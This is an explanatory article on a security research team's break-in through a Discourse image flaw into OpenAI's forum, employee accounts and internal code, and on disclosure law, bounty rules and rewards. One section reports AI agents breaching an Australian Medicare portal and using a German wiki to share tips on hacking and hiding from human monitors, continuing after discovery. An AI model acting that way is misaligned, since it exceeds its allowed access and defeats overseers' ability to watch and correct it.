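At least the employees whose accounts Hacktron entered probably learned about it, though neither company has confirmed this. OpenAI had to find out whether the employee named on the pull request had opened it, and the obvious way was to ask. It also ended the affected sessions, so some people would have had to log in again.

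OpenAI has previously warned users about a breach of far less sensitive data than a ChatGPT account usually holds. In November 2025 an attacker stole data, including names, email addresses, rough locations and browser details, from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyze traffic on its website for developers. OpenAI announced the breach publicly, stopped using Mixpanel in its live services and said it was notifying affected organizations and users directly. In that case someone had taken the data, whereas most forum users had only been exposed to a flaw that, as far as anyone has shown, nobody used against them.

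A closer case is from 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its AI. Digital Trends, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI told its employees and board but not the public or the FBI, because the hacker had stolen no data belonging to users or partners. If OpenAI still uses that test, it had no reason to announce Hacktron's break-in, since the researchers reached internal code and employees' accounts but report entering no customer's account.

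The test only works if OpenAI knows that nobody else used the same route. 三村 found no evidence of real attacks, but an outsider would be unlikely to find any. The evidence would be in the two companies' logs:

- **OpenAI's login records.** A forum token that someone had used to open ChatGPT or Codex would stand out, provided that OpenAI recorded which service each token came from and kept the records for long enough.
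- **Discourse's server records.** Hacktron's researchers told CyberScoop's readers, through their published research, that some of their attacks on image decoders succeeded "only after thousands of image uploads". An earlier attacker might have left a similar trail of failed uploads on the forum.

OpenAI evidently checked its logs to some extent, because it could describe what Hacktron's researchers had read. It has not said publicly whether it also searched the logs from the months before 25 July or asked Discourse to do so, and this is the most important gap in its account.

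### Whether OpenAI had to notify anyone

The laws that could apply here have different triggers, and a serious break-in can meet none of them. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, concerns people's data, California's SB 53 concerns catastrophic harm from AI models, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act concerns the security of products on sale.

The GDPR comes closest to requiring notification. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data". A flaw that nobody has used doesn't meet that definition, so this one did not by itself create a duty to tell forum users, even though it exposed all of them.

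The researchers entered employees' ChatGPT accounts, which contain at least a name and an email address and usually a history of conversations. They also had administrator access to the forum, and a Discourse administrator can look up members' email and IP addresses. It isn't known whether they looked up any.

The law would still have to cover the people concerned. It probably covers forum members in the EU, because OpenAI offers its services there, but it may well not cover an American employee working in San Francisco. Hacktron hasn't said which employees' accounts it entered or where they work.

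If there was a breach in this sense, OpenAI had to notify a regulator unless the breach was "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. A company has 72 hours to do so after becoming aware of the breach, even if it has already fixed the flaw. OpenAI was aware by 22:49 UTC on 25 July, when it confirmed the fix, so the deadline would have passed by the same time on 28 July.

OpenAI could reasonably argue that the risk was low. The researchers reported what they had done and say they avoided learning anything sensitive, and European regulators' guidance lets a company consider how far it can trust the recipient of the data. But OpenAI had no contract with Hacktron at the time and was largely relying on the word of strangers, although it could confirm much of what they said from its own logs. The argument would fail if those logs showed that someone else had broken in earlier.

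The threshold for telling the affected people is higher. The breach must be "likely to result in a high risk" to them, and on the public facts, Hacktron's break-in doesn't meet that standard. Companies must keep internal records of even those breaches too minor to report, so OpenAI should at least have a written assessment of this one if any European's data was involved. Regulators don't routinely publish the notifications they receive, so the lack of a public notice isn't evidence that OpenAI failed to notify them.

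**California's ordinary breach law** would matter more for the employees, many of whom presumably live there. It requires notice when an unauthorized person has "acquired" certain unencrypted personal information, or when a company reasonably believes so. This includes Social Security numbers, medical information, and a username together with its password. Opening an account probably doesn't count as acquiring information, but copying a conversation about someone's medical treatment might. Hacktron reports no such copying, so the law probably didn't require notice, but that depends on what was in the accounts and what the researchers opened.

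**SB 53**, California's law on the most advanced AI models, has applied since January 2026. It requires their developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and sooner if lives are in immediate danger. There are four kinds:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that results in death or bodily injury (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model)
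- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

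Hacktron's break-in meets none of these triggers. The researchers reached a code repository, and no one has reported that they reached any weights. Even if they had copied the weights of OpenAI's best model, the first trigger would not have applied unless someone was hurt as a result. That seems to me a strange threshold for a law about dangerous models.

**The Cyber Resilience Act** covers hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, 48 days after the break-in and two days before Hacktron's post. A manufacturer must now send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a flaw in its product is "actively exploited". OpenAI learned of this flaw and fixed it well before these duties began.

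There are other obstacles besides the timing. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it", and researchers who report flaws in good faith are not malicious actors. It is also unclear whether the flaw was in a covered product. A website on its own usually isn't covered, but ChatGPT's phone app and the version of Codex that people install on their computers probably are, and the login system they depend on could count as part of them.

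If the same break-in happened today, it would be harder to decide whether OpenAI had to report it, because the Act also requires reports of "severe" incidents, malicious or not. An incident can be severe if it is "capable of leading to the introduction or execution of malicious code" in a product or its users' systems. Someone who can propose changes to OpenAI's internal code is at least partway to being able to introduce such code. How close they are depends on what review a change must pass before it reaches a product, which OpenAI hasn't described.

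So the public facts establish no clear duty to notify anyone outside the company, and the only substantial doubt is about the GDPR. OpenAI could still have chosen to tell forum users. Doing so would have embarrassed the company somewhat, but it would have given users a reason to check their accounts for anything they didn't recognize.

### Incidents caused by OpenAI's own agents

OpenAI faced much more pressure in 2026 over cases where its own AI agents had broken into others' systems. Agents are AI systems that work through a task by themselves, often using the internet and other software.

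The clearest example is in Australia. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The German case differed because outsiders discovered it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a mostly abandoned German-language wiki about programming, as a private message board. Independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits and shared tips for cheating, hacking and hiding their behavior from human monitors. About half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The agents tried to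 continue even after being caught.

On 10 August, Congressman Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI about several security incidents involving its models that had come to light in July. OpenAI answered on 31 August. In a second letter two days later, Casar (2026) called the answer "insufficient", complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for, and criticized security errors by OpenAI and in the outside software it relied on. This second letter is about the agents, and Hacktron's break-in was not yet public when he wrote it.

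It is reasonable to expect faster and fuller disclosure when a company's own agent breaks into someone else's system, because the victim may not know about the intrusion and the company has the best record of what its agent did. Until the company reports the intrusion, a victim that doesn't know about it can't fix the vulnerability, check what the agent took or warn the people whose data was there. Australia's government lost roughly two to three months this way.

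When outsiders report a flaw to its owner, the party that needs the information already has it. OpenAI could repair its login without telling anybody, and Discourse had its own report from Hacktron. Some weeks of silence are also normal under coordinated disclosure. An agent incident, however, can also reveal something about how a model behaves, which matters to everyone who uses or regulates that model. The wiki messages about avoiding human monitors come much closer to SB 53's deception trigger than anything in Hacktron's report, although that trigger also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk.

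Forum users don't fall clearly on either side of this distinction. Like the Australian government, they had a stake in a system they couldn't inspect, and they depended on OpenAI to tell them if anyone had misused it. The reasons for silence also stopped applying to them fairly quickly, because both companies had their fixes ready by 28 July. But Hacktron gave the first public explanation of the risk to users' ChatGPT accounts, 47 days later.

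## Did the researchers stay within OpenAI's rules?

The researchers probably broke OpenAI's rules, judging by the July 2024 version, the latest full text that is easy to find. Hacktron's researchers broke into a forum that OpenAI says it had excluded from testing, and then entered employees' accounts, apparently without permission. They reported the flaw within hours and say they tried not to learn anything confidential.

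### The rules in July 2026

OpenAI listed ten rules on its 2024 page. Fortune (2023) also reported ten when the program opened in April 2023 and quoted the same confidentiality clause, so the rules seem to have changed little in the first 15 months. In June 2026 OpenAI's disclosure policy still referred readers to the bounty page for details. OpenAI may have reworded the rules after July 2024, so any verdict on Hacktron is provisional. Four of the ten matter most here. They limited which systems researchers could test and when they could publish, required them to use their own accounts unless OpenAI authorized an exception, and required them to stop once a flaw exposed other people's data.

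The login flaw was the kind of problem OpenAI wanted reported. Fortune reports that in 2023 the company asked hackers to look at authentication (how a system checks who someone is) and authorization (how it checks what they may do). OpenAI's newer Safety Bug Bounty also refers anyone who finds access "beyond authorized permissions" to the security program, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*.

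TechTarget noted in 2023 that OpenAI did not accept reports of attacks involving stolen or leaked credentials. A broad reading of that exclusion could cover login tokens taken from a forum's server, but companies usually mean passwords from old breaches. OpenAI paid for the finding, so it evidently didn't apply the exclusion here.

### Was the forum already excluded?

In its comment on the award, OpenAI wrote that testing the forum "was explicitly excluded from our bug bounty program". The comment came weeks after the report, but it seems to mean that the exclusion was already in force when the researchers did their testing. rootxharsh and colleagues reproduce the comment without disputing it, and they would have had good reason to object if OpenAI had added the exclusion afterwards.

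The forum probably wasn't excluded when the program began. In *OpenAI is now offering a Bug Bounty Program*, a 2023 thread on the forum, a user asked for the forum to be added to the list of out-of-scope sites because it ran on Discourse. The available copy of the 2024 rules lacks the list of targets. OpenAI most likely added the forum to the out-of-scope list between the launch and July 2026, but only a saved copy of the list from that July could confirm it.

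Even without an explicit exclusion, the forum at community.openai.com would probably have been off limits, because OpenAI told researchers to test only what was in scope. An explicit exclusion would have been necessary only if OpenAI's list of in-scope targets covered every address ending in openai.com, as some companies' lists do.

In its post, Hacktron calls the forum "an OpenAI service" and doesn't say whether the team checked the scope before starting. The team members were experienced bounty hunters, so they presumably knew to check.

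### The forum, the accounts and the pull request

If OpenAI's rules already listed the forum as out of scope, the researchers broke them as soon as they attacked it. Their administrator access also exposed members' data, so on a strict reading of the rules they should have stopped and reported the problem immediately. Instead, they first checked whether it affected other OpenAI products.

According to Trent, the researchers already had a working attack using the image flaw on their own copy of Discourse before they used it against OpenAI's forum. They needed the live forum only to find out whether a break-in there would give access to OpenAI accounts.

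The researchers' use of employee accounts is the clearest breach of the 2024 rules. Those rules allowed the use of other people's accounts only with OpenAI's authorization, and nothing in Hacktron's timeline suggests that OpenAI gave it.

Once the researchers controlled the forum, they could have demonstrated the login flaw by signing in with their own OpenAI accounts, taking their own tokens from the server and using those to open their own ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI would then have known that a forum login could open ChatGPT, and no employee's account would have been involved. However, this test wouldn't have shown that an employee's account led to internal code.

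It is also hard to enter someone's account without seeing anything private. For example, ChatGPT normally displays the titles of past conversations, and a title alone can reveal a medical or legal problem. Whether the researchers saw any titles depends on how they used the tokens, which they don't describe in detail.

OpenAI's rule against accessing, changing or using its confidential data also covers the pull request, because the researchers opened it using someone else's access. The pull request was still a restrained choice, since they could have proved the same thing by downloading code.

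OpenAI could find the pull request in its own records, whereas a screenshot of the repositories the employee's Codex could access would have been easy to fake. But a screenshot would have been even less intrusive, because it would have left OpenAI's systems unchanged. The pull request also put an employee's name on a change the employee hadn't made.

The researchers also did not follow a smaller rule. OpenAI had told researchers to use Bugcrowd to communicate about vulnerabilities, but they also wrote to friends at OpenAI on X, though few security teams would object to an extra warning that someone could reach their code.

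### An OpenAI flaw behind another company's server

The login flaw was in scope, but the researchers demonstrated it through a system that was out of scope, which is the hardest problem for both sides. The flaw mattered only to someone who controlled a server that accepted OpenAI's login. In this type of login, the most powerful tokens often go straight to the website's server, where an ordinary visitor can't inspect them. A researcher who stayed in scope might therefore have suspected the flaw without being able to show it.

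The Record reported that OpenAI's early program covered connections to third-party services, and TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* also mentions third-party targets. But a company can welcome reports about its connection to a vendor without allowing anyone to attack the vendor. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires tests involving MCP, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools, to comply with the third parties' terms. If the same requirement applied to the forum, whether the researchers stayed within OpenAI's rules would depend on Discourse's terms.

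In an undated copy of its HackerOne rules, Discourse told researchers to test only try.discourse.org, a public demonstration site, and to use only accounts they owned or had permission to use. It warned that it would probably close reports about other addresses as ineligible. It made no exception for forums it hosted for customers, so OpenAI's forum was also off limits under these rules.

Discourse wanted to receive reports about such forums. In *Security report from third-party researcher*, a thread on its support site, a customer with a Discourse-hosted forum asked what to do with an outsider's report and was advised to try having the researcher submit it directly. Discourse also answered Hacktron's report within a day, even though the researchers had tested the wrong site.

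OpenAI alone could not have authorized the forum break-in, because Discourse was responsible for the server and other customers might have depended on it. OpenAI could let outsiders test its own login, and could offer them test accounts or ask staff to volunteer theirs. Discourse lists access to another site's data in a "multi-tenant environment", where several customers share one system, as a critical flaw. It isn't known whether OpenAI's forum shared its server, and Hacktron doesn't report reaching any other forum.

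Other companies also restrict testing of sites run by third parties. The bug bounty platform HackerOne tells members in its *Community Site Code of Conduct and Policies* not to test its community site, because an outside vendor hosts it. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* warns that third parties run some sites on GitHub's subdomains, and tells researchers to test only sites they know GitHub operates.

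Researchers could also ask OpenAI for permission before testing, but OpenAI hadn't made it easy to find out how. In early July 2026, an OpenAI help page told researchers that the company's disclosure policy explained how to request authorization. The June version of that policy had no such instructions and only pointed to the bounty page. Hacktron could still have asked through Bugcrowd.

OpenAI could improve on this arrangement by setting up a test website that uses the real OpenAI login but holds only dummy accounts. If researchers had full control of the site's server, they could look for flaws like this one without breaking into anything. The November partnership that EconoTimes reported may do something similar in private, but it helps only one firm and leaves other researchers in the same position as Hacktron in July.

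### Was the extra testing justified?

The best argument for the researchers is that a report without a demonstration can get a low rating. If they had shown only that they controlled the forum, OpenAI could have closed the report as out of scope and referred them to Discourse. The login flaw might then have stayed open. OpenAI also had the final say on ratings, which gave researchers a reason to prove a flaw's impact. Uzonyi's trouble in getting OpenAI to accept his report of leaked health information suggests that it was reasonable to worry about a low rating.

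OpenAI encourages strong demonstrations. When it raised its rewards in November, it added a bonus for high-quality reports, and Pogorelec writes that the company values a reliable proof of concept partly because it demonstrates a bug's impact. Researchers who want the bonus have to show what a flaw can do, but the rule that they use only their own accounts limits how far they can go. This conflict is greatest when a flaw matters mainly because it exposes other people.

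Hacktron also has a fair claim to good faith, because it chose a restrained proof and OpenAI's review reportedly found that Hacktron had read little.

In OpenAI's favor, the limits protect people who never agreed to take part. The employees had not consented to strangers using their accounts, nor had Discourse consented to an attack on its server. OpenAI also said it needed the rules to "distinguish between good-faith hacking and malicious attacks". Its engineers can't tell a stranger's motives from a login record. If the rules let outsiders enter employees' accounts whenever they thought it would strengthen a report, an intruder caught in one could claim to be writing a report.

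The timing also favors OpenAI, because the researchers had already filed a report when they entered the employee accounts. They could have sent OpenAI a demonstration on their own accounts and asked whether it wanted proof involving an employee. If OpenAI had dismissed the report, they could have argued for a higher rating or asked for permission to go further. Waiting would have left the flaw open for longer, but entering more accounts helped close it only by making the report more persuasive.

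Breaking into the forum is therefore easier to justify than entering the accounts. The researchers might never have confirmed the login flaw without controlling a server like the forum's. Once they controlled one, they could show most of the danger using their own accounts.

### Did Hacktron publish too early?

OpenAI's confidentiality rule has drawn complaints since the program began. TechTarget wrote in 2023 that such terms frustrate researchers by denying them credit and letting companies fix flaws silently. The complaint fits this case fairly well, since forum users learned of the risk from Hacktron, not OpenAI.

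Hacktron probably had OpenAI's permission to publish, since OpenAI asked for a link to be removed, which would make little sense if it objected to the whole post. Without permission, the researchers would have had no right to publish under the 2024 rules, even after 90 days, because that was only OpenAI's target for answering.

It is less clear whether the researchers followed Discourse's rules. HackerOne requires anyone who submits a report to agree to the relevant program's policy. The undated copy of Discourse's policy required researchers to wait 90 days after the release of a fix before disclosing anything about a flaw, their methods or how to exploit it. Counting from Discourse's advisory of 28 July, the wait ended on 26 October, so Hacktron published its post 43 days early.

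Discourse may have changed this rule or agreed to an earlier date. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* let a researcher and a company publish on any timetable they both accept. Discourse had also already disclosed the flaw, although its advisory didn't explain how it could be used to get into OpenAI's accounts. Hacktron writes that it coordinated the patch with both companies, but doesn't say whether Discourse approved the publication date.

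### What the payment leaves unclear

In its comment, OpenAI separates the finding from the "actions against Discourse", which lets it reward useful information without appearing to pay for an attack on its supplier. A company can pay for a finding without promising legal protection for everything the researchers did to get it.

OpenAI offered safe harbor only for research that followed its rules. Its decision to pay shows that it valued the login finding, and it could mean any of three things about the researchers' protection:

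- OpenAI considered the work on its own login protected, and only the forum testing unprotected.
- It thought that the researchers had lost their protection altogether, but saw no reason to pursue them.
- It never decided, because nobody was planning legal action.

The largest gap in OpenAI's comment is that it doesn't mention the employee accounts. Those accounts were OpenAI's own concern, and entering them broke the rules more clearly than anything else in the part of the attack that involved OpenAI. Another researcher could conclude that OpenAI tolerates this kind of access when the finding is important enough, or that Hacktron was lucky.

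OpenAI openly makes some exceptions in its Safety Bug Bounty, where it considers certain findings outside the listed categories case by case. Researchers therefore know they might be paid for reporting an unlisted problem, but they also need to know before they start whether OpenAI might treat their testing as an attack.

Even a clear promise from OpenAI would not have stopped Discourse from suing over its server. OpenAI based its policy on disclose.io, a project that publishes model rules for companies that want to protect researchers. The model text includes a warning that safe harbor doesn't bind independent third parties.

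The question is now mostly theoretical for Hacktron, because OpenAI is working with the company and there is no public sign that OpenAI or Discourse has threatened legal action. OpenAI could help future researchers by stating which parts of Hacktron's work it considers authorized, especially the use of employees' accounts.

### The researchers' legal position

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, can make it a crime to access a computer without authorization. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must be testing, investigating or correcting a flaw "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". They must also use what they learn mainly to make the kind of system they accessed, or its users, safer.

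Hacktron's work seems to fit OpenAI's rules. The researchers reported the flaws on the day they used them, made a harmless change as proof and waited for fixes before publishing. The publicity helped their business, but that doesn't rule out good faith, since professional researchers commonly gain from their findings. A prosecutor arguing against good faith would probably start with the employee accounts.

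The 2022 policy doesn't depend on a bounty program's scope, so breaking OpenAI's rules would not by itself remove the policy's protection. But the policy is only an instruction to federal prosecutors. The department can change it, and it gives defendants no rights in court. State prosecutors don't have to follow it, and California has its own computer crime law. Companies can still sue for damages under the federal Act.

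The policy leaves another gap for researchers based in India, as Hacktron's are, because an American department's instructions do not bind Indian authorities. India's Information Technology Act makes people liable to pay compensation if they access a computer without permission from its owner or the person in charge of it. If they do so dishonestly or fraudulently, they can go to prison for up to three years. Researchers who report what they find have a good defense against the criminal charge, but the Act has no general exemption for security research. Permission is the safest protection under Indian law, and Discourse would have had to give it for the forum's server.

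## Was $6,500 a fair reward?

In summer 2026, $6,500 was probably the most OpenAI ordinarily paid for a critical flaw, but it was a small sum for a way into employees' accounts and internal code. OpenAI could have paid up to $100,000 if it had judged the finding exceptional, so the dispute is mostly about whether it should have.

### OpenAI's reward table

When the bounty program opened in 2023, OpenAI tied its rewards to Bugcrowd's severity ratings. GBHackers, a security news site, listed the amounts.

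| Bugcrowd rating | Ordinary reward in 2023 |
|---|---|
| P1 (critical) | $2,000–$6,500 |
| P2 (high) | $1,000–$2,000 |
| P3 (medium) | $500–$1,000 |
| P4 (low) | $200–$500 |
| P5 (informational) | Nothing |

OpenAI could also pay up to $20,000 for "exceptional discoveries", though Fortune noted that the company did little to clarify what would qualify. In March 2025, OpenAI raised this maximum to $100,000 for what its *Security on the path to AGI* called "exceptional and differentiated critical findings". Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reported that the maximum was still $100,000 in 2026.

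OpenAI's ordinary reward amounts for summer 2026 are less certain. Its Bugcrowd page still gave a range of $200 to $6,500 in July 2024, and no later table from before November 2026 is easy to find. The old amounts probably still applied, because two awards match the limits of the old P1 range. Hacktron received the maximum of $6,500, and Uzonyi received the minimum of $2,000 for a report of leaked health information that OpenAI also rated P1.

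OpenAI's increase in November 2026 also suggests that $6,500 was low. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the medium, high and critical ranges more than quadrupled on average. Four times the old P1 midpoint of $4,250 is $17,000, which could be the midpoint of a range from $4,000 to $30,000. The new ordinary maximum for a critical flaw is $30,000.

OpenAI hasn't published the rating it gave Hacktron's report. In the old table, only P1 rewards reach $6,500. OpenAI may have rated the report P2 if it used its discretion to pay more than usual, or if it had already raised the P2 range without announcing it. A P1 rating with a reward at the top of the range is a simpler explanation, and would mean OpenAI considered the login flaw critical but not exceptional.

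Hacktron's $6,500 reward was high by the standards of the program's early days. Fortune reported that the first 14 findings earned an average of $1,287.50, with most rewards between $200 and $300. But one researcher had already received $6,500 by then.

### The case for a larger award

According to Trent, OpenAI paid for "employee ChatGPT/Codex takeover plus a demonstrated write path into the internal monorepo" (OpenAI's shared code repository). "Write path" slightly overstates the access, since the researchers only proposed a change. But they did show that an outsider could act as an OpenAI employee inside the company's private code.

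If the repository holds OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets", as the Wall Street Journal's sources said, a competitor with that access could have learned which methods work without paying for the experiments. A criminal could have searched the code for passwords or further flaws.

Theo Jaffee, a technology commentator, argued that a buyer who wanted the whole repository copied would have paid far more than OpenAI did. Trent quotes two of his figures, "1,000 times" and "$100 million". Both are guesses, and they are far apart, since 1,000 times the award is $6.5 million. Jaffee may have meant one as the price of access and the other as the value of the code. Trent says it doesn't matter whether either figure is right, because he is concerned with the gap between "bounty math and asset value".

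Legal payments make a better comparison. In 2026 Meta paid $157,000, about 24 times Hacktron's award, for a report showing how to read and change 507 of its private repositories. That access was broader than what Hacktron demonstrated, but of the same kind. Fortune (2017) reports that Facebook paid Andrew Leonov $40,000, its largest bounty at the time, for a way to run commands on its servers through ImageMagick, the program that passed Hacktron's image to libheif. This older payment is less comparable because Leonov's finding resembles the forum half of Hacktron's attack, which OpenAI had excluded from its program.

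OpenAI's own new reward table offers the best comparison. Since November, a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex can earn $30,000 before bonuses, more than four times what Hacktron received. If OpenAI placed Hacktron's report at the same point in the new range as in the old one, it would pay $30,000 today.

The increase came too late for Hacktron. OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports it had not yet rewarded and promised to make up the difference on awards from the previous 30 days, but it had paid Hacktron about two months before the announcement. The researchers would have qualified for the higher range if OpenAI had taken until mid-October to decide on their reward.

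The later increase suggests that by the autumn OpenAI no longer thought its old rewards were enough to get the reports it wanted. It doesn't prove that the earlier reward was unfair, since companies also raise rewards to attract more people or compete with other programs.

### Does the forum exclusion justify the amount?

In its comment on the award, OpenAI said it was paying only for the flaw on its own side. This is a good reason to pay nothing for the image flaw, which was in other people's software on another company's server. It is a weaker reason to pay only $6,500 for the login flaw, because that flaw exposed the employees' accounts and the code.

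To exploit the login flaw, an attacker first had to control a server that accepted OpenAI's login. Reviewers often lower a rating when an attack depends on something difficult, so OpenAI could have argued that the flaw was less serious. But Hacktron's researchers gained control of such a server within about two days of starting on the image software, and they say any other service using the same login would have worked too. If the award was a P1 at the top of its range, OpenAI doesn't seem to have lowered the rating much.

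A stronger argument for OpenAI, which it has not made publicly, is that the researchers probably broke its rules by entering employees' accounts. The company could reasonably reserve $100,000 rewards for people who follow those rules.

### Should a bounty match what a criminal would pay?

A company sets a bounty at what it thinks it must pay to get useful reports, which can be far less than the damage a flaw could cause. A criminal buyer has to offer more, partly because the seller risks prison and can't go to court if the buyer refuses to pay.

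There are also reasons to doubt that a buyer would have paid Jaffee's prices. OpenAI could close this route within a day of learning about it, so the access might have vanished before the buyer used it. The buyer would also have had to copy the code unnoticed, through an employee's account whose permissions they didn't know. If, for illustration, they saw a 10% chance of successfully taking something useful, the code would have to be worth at least $65 million to them to justify paying $6.5 million. A foreign government or a large competitor might value it that highly, but most criminals would struggle to resell it for close to that much. No one has shown that a buyer willing to pay these prices existed.

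Matching criminal prices could also backfire. If OpenAI offered millions of dollars for a single login flaw, its own engineers would have a reason to leave flaws in place and tell a friend where to look.

OpenAI mostly competes for honest researchers, who can choose to work for another bounty program or for paying clients instead. Meta's $157,000 is therefore a better guide to whether OpenAI's rewards were adequate than Jaffee's $100 million.

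### Do larger bounties bring better reports?

Research on bounty programs suggests that higher rewards have only a small effect on the total number of reports. *Hacking for Good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) estimates from HackerOne data that a 10% increase in bounties brings only 1% to 2% more reports (an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2). At that rate, doubling every reward would bring roughly 7% to 15% more. Sridhar and Ng take this as a sign that many researchers are not mainly working for the money.

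Rewards seem to matter more for the most serious flaws. In July 2024 Google raised its bounties by up to 200% for the findings with the highest impact. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang et al., 2025) found that Google then received more high-value reports, some from experienced researchers who had shifted their attention and others from skilled newcomers. Other changes at Google may have contributed. High-value reports are the ones OpenAI most needs, and Hacktron's was one of them.

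How a program structures its rewards may matter as well as how much it pays. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared Chrome's and Firefox's programs over three years. Chrome's usually paid small sums but occasionally very large ones, while Firefox's paid a fixed sum. Each program cost a little under $600,000, but Chrome's paid 501 bounties and Firefox's paid 190. The browsers differed in other ways, so the payment structure may explain only part of the gap.

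OpenAI's reward table in summer 2026 was closer to Chrome's, with modest ordinary rewards and a much higher maximum of $100,000. A large top prize attracts people only if they think they could win it. Researchers who see that a path to OpenAI's internal code earned $6,500 may reasonably wonder what would count as exceptional. That doubt affects who will look for the next flaw, which makes it a more practical objection for OpenAI than the comparison with criminal prices.

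### What Hacktron gained besides the money

Hacktron does not appear to have objected to the sum. rootxharsh and colleagues report it without comment in the introduction to their post, though they had business reasons to stay polite.

They also got a lot of publicity. National newspapers and broadcasters covered the break-in. Less than two months after the post, OpenAI announced it would work with Hacktron, though EconoTimes doesn't mention what OpenAI is paying for that work, if anything. For a young company looking for customers, the attention alone was probably worth much more than the bounty.

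This supports the view that reputation can make up for a low reward, but Hacktron is an unusually favorable example. It had a product to advertise and a story that involved two of the best-known AI companies. Someone working alone who finds an equally serious flaw in a less dramatic way may get little besides the money.

Some researchers want neither. Joshua Rogers, who handled Opera Software's bounty program for two years, writes that he reports through such programs only because it is "generally impossible to get a human response any other way". A larger reward would make little difference to him, but a security team that answered its email might. This is one person's experience, but it fits Sridhar and Ng's finding that the size of the reward has a weak effect overall.

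AI may push rewards down. In July 2026 the newsletter tl;dr sec summarized the view of Luke Stephens, a well-known bounty hunter, that AI models let many more people find critical flaws, which has increased supply and lowered payouts. He also says the best hunters now spend hundreds to thousands of dollars a month on AI, and he worries that this could shut out talented people who can't afford it. His view is informed opinion rather than measurement, and OpenAI's increase in November went in the opposite direction. If he is right about costs, a program that pays little will increasingly get reports only from people who already have money or an employer to cover the expense.

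### Would larger rewards encourage reckless testing?

A researcher who hopes for $100,000 might go further into a company's systems than necessary, but there is little direct evidence on this. Hacktron's case doesn't settle the question. Its researchers entered employees' accounts even though the program's ordinary maximum was probably $6,500, but they may have had the $100,000 in mind.

How a company judges impact probably matters more than how much it pays. If the reward depends on the damage a researcher demonstrates, each extra account they access strengthens their case for more money. OpenAI could instead have its engineers, who can see the permissions and logs, work out what a flaw would have allowed and base the reward on that. Researchers could then test only on their own accounts without reducing their reward.

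OpenAI could also state that it reduces rewards when researchers break the rules. Larger rewards would then make researchers more careful, because they would have more to lose.

### The award against the cost of the work

Several accounts say the researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI, but they disagree about what the money covered. GenK's *Ba tin tặc tốn chưa đầy 3.000 USD, dùng Claude đột nhập* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, links the figure only to the OpenAI break-in. Trent says it covered the whole HEIF Heist project, including the work on Slack, Meta and GitHub Enterprise. Hacktron's own page for the project doesn't list a cost.

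On either reading, the AI used for the OpenAI attack cost less than $3,000, because the attack was the start of the wider project. That leaves more than $3,500 of the award to pay for the researchers' time.

The hourly rate depends on how long they worked, which Hacktron hasn't published. If the three of them worked 100 hours in total, $3,500 comes to $35 an hour, and at 200 hours, $17.50. They say they went from the first discovery to OpenAI's code in less than 72 hours. Three people working for 72 hours without sleep would have put in 216 hours, at about $16 an hour.

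They probably worked fewer than 72 hours in those three days, which would raise the hourly figure. But the 72 hours leave out the months they had already spent studying AI companies and the time they spent writing the reports and answering questions. People who live on bounties also have to cover the time they spend on searches that find nothing. If Trent is right about the $3,000, the AI for this one attack may have cost only a few hundred dollars, and nearly all the cost was labor.

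The award more than covered the AI bill, but it may not have paid three specialists a normal wage. Under the November table, a $30,000 award would leave at least $27,000 after the same AI costs, or at least $270 an hour for 100 hours of work.

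## How did Discourse and other companies respond to the same image flaw?

Discourse had a fix ready two days after Hacktron reported the image flaw, and it published an advisory the next day. Hacktron then looked for similar weaknesses at other companies in a project it calls HEIF Heist. Next.js and GitHub have published dated fixes for what it found. There is too little public information about Slack, Meta and Shopify to compare them fairly with OpenAI.

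The project began after the Discourse report, when the researchers wondered how many other applications relied on the same image software, libheif. According to rootxharsh and colleagues, they traced it to Slack, Meta, GitHub Enterprise and several web frameworks, including Ruby on Rails, Next.js, Astro and Gatsby. A fourth researcher, Sudhanshu Rajbhar, joined the original three. Johnson dates the project page to 17 September, four days after the post about OpenAI.

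According to Hacktron, an attacker first uploads test images to work out which version of libheif a site is running, then sends an image built for that version. No single image worked on every site. So the companies received related reports from the same team, but they didn't all have the same flaw to fix.

### Discourse's response

Hacktron reported the flaw to Discourse through HackerOne on Saturday 25 July. Discourse replied on Sunday, had a fix ready on Monday and published its advisory, GHSA-vhm9-85gw-x335, on Tuesday. Discourse didn't wait for Debian, whose update came 12 days after Discourse's fix.

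Discourse also started processing images inside a sandbox. The sandbox will probably matter more in the long run than the fix, because libheif has had many other flaws this year.

Discourse could install the fix itself on the forums it hosts, including OpenAI's. People who run their own forums had to rebuild them, because the usual update through the browser doesn't replace the base image, the part of the installation that contains libheif.

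To rebuild, the owner has to log in to the server, download the current installation scripts and run a command that normally takes the forum offline for a few minutes. An owner who skipped this could have been running the newest version of Discourse with the vulnerable decoder.

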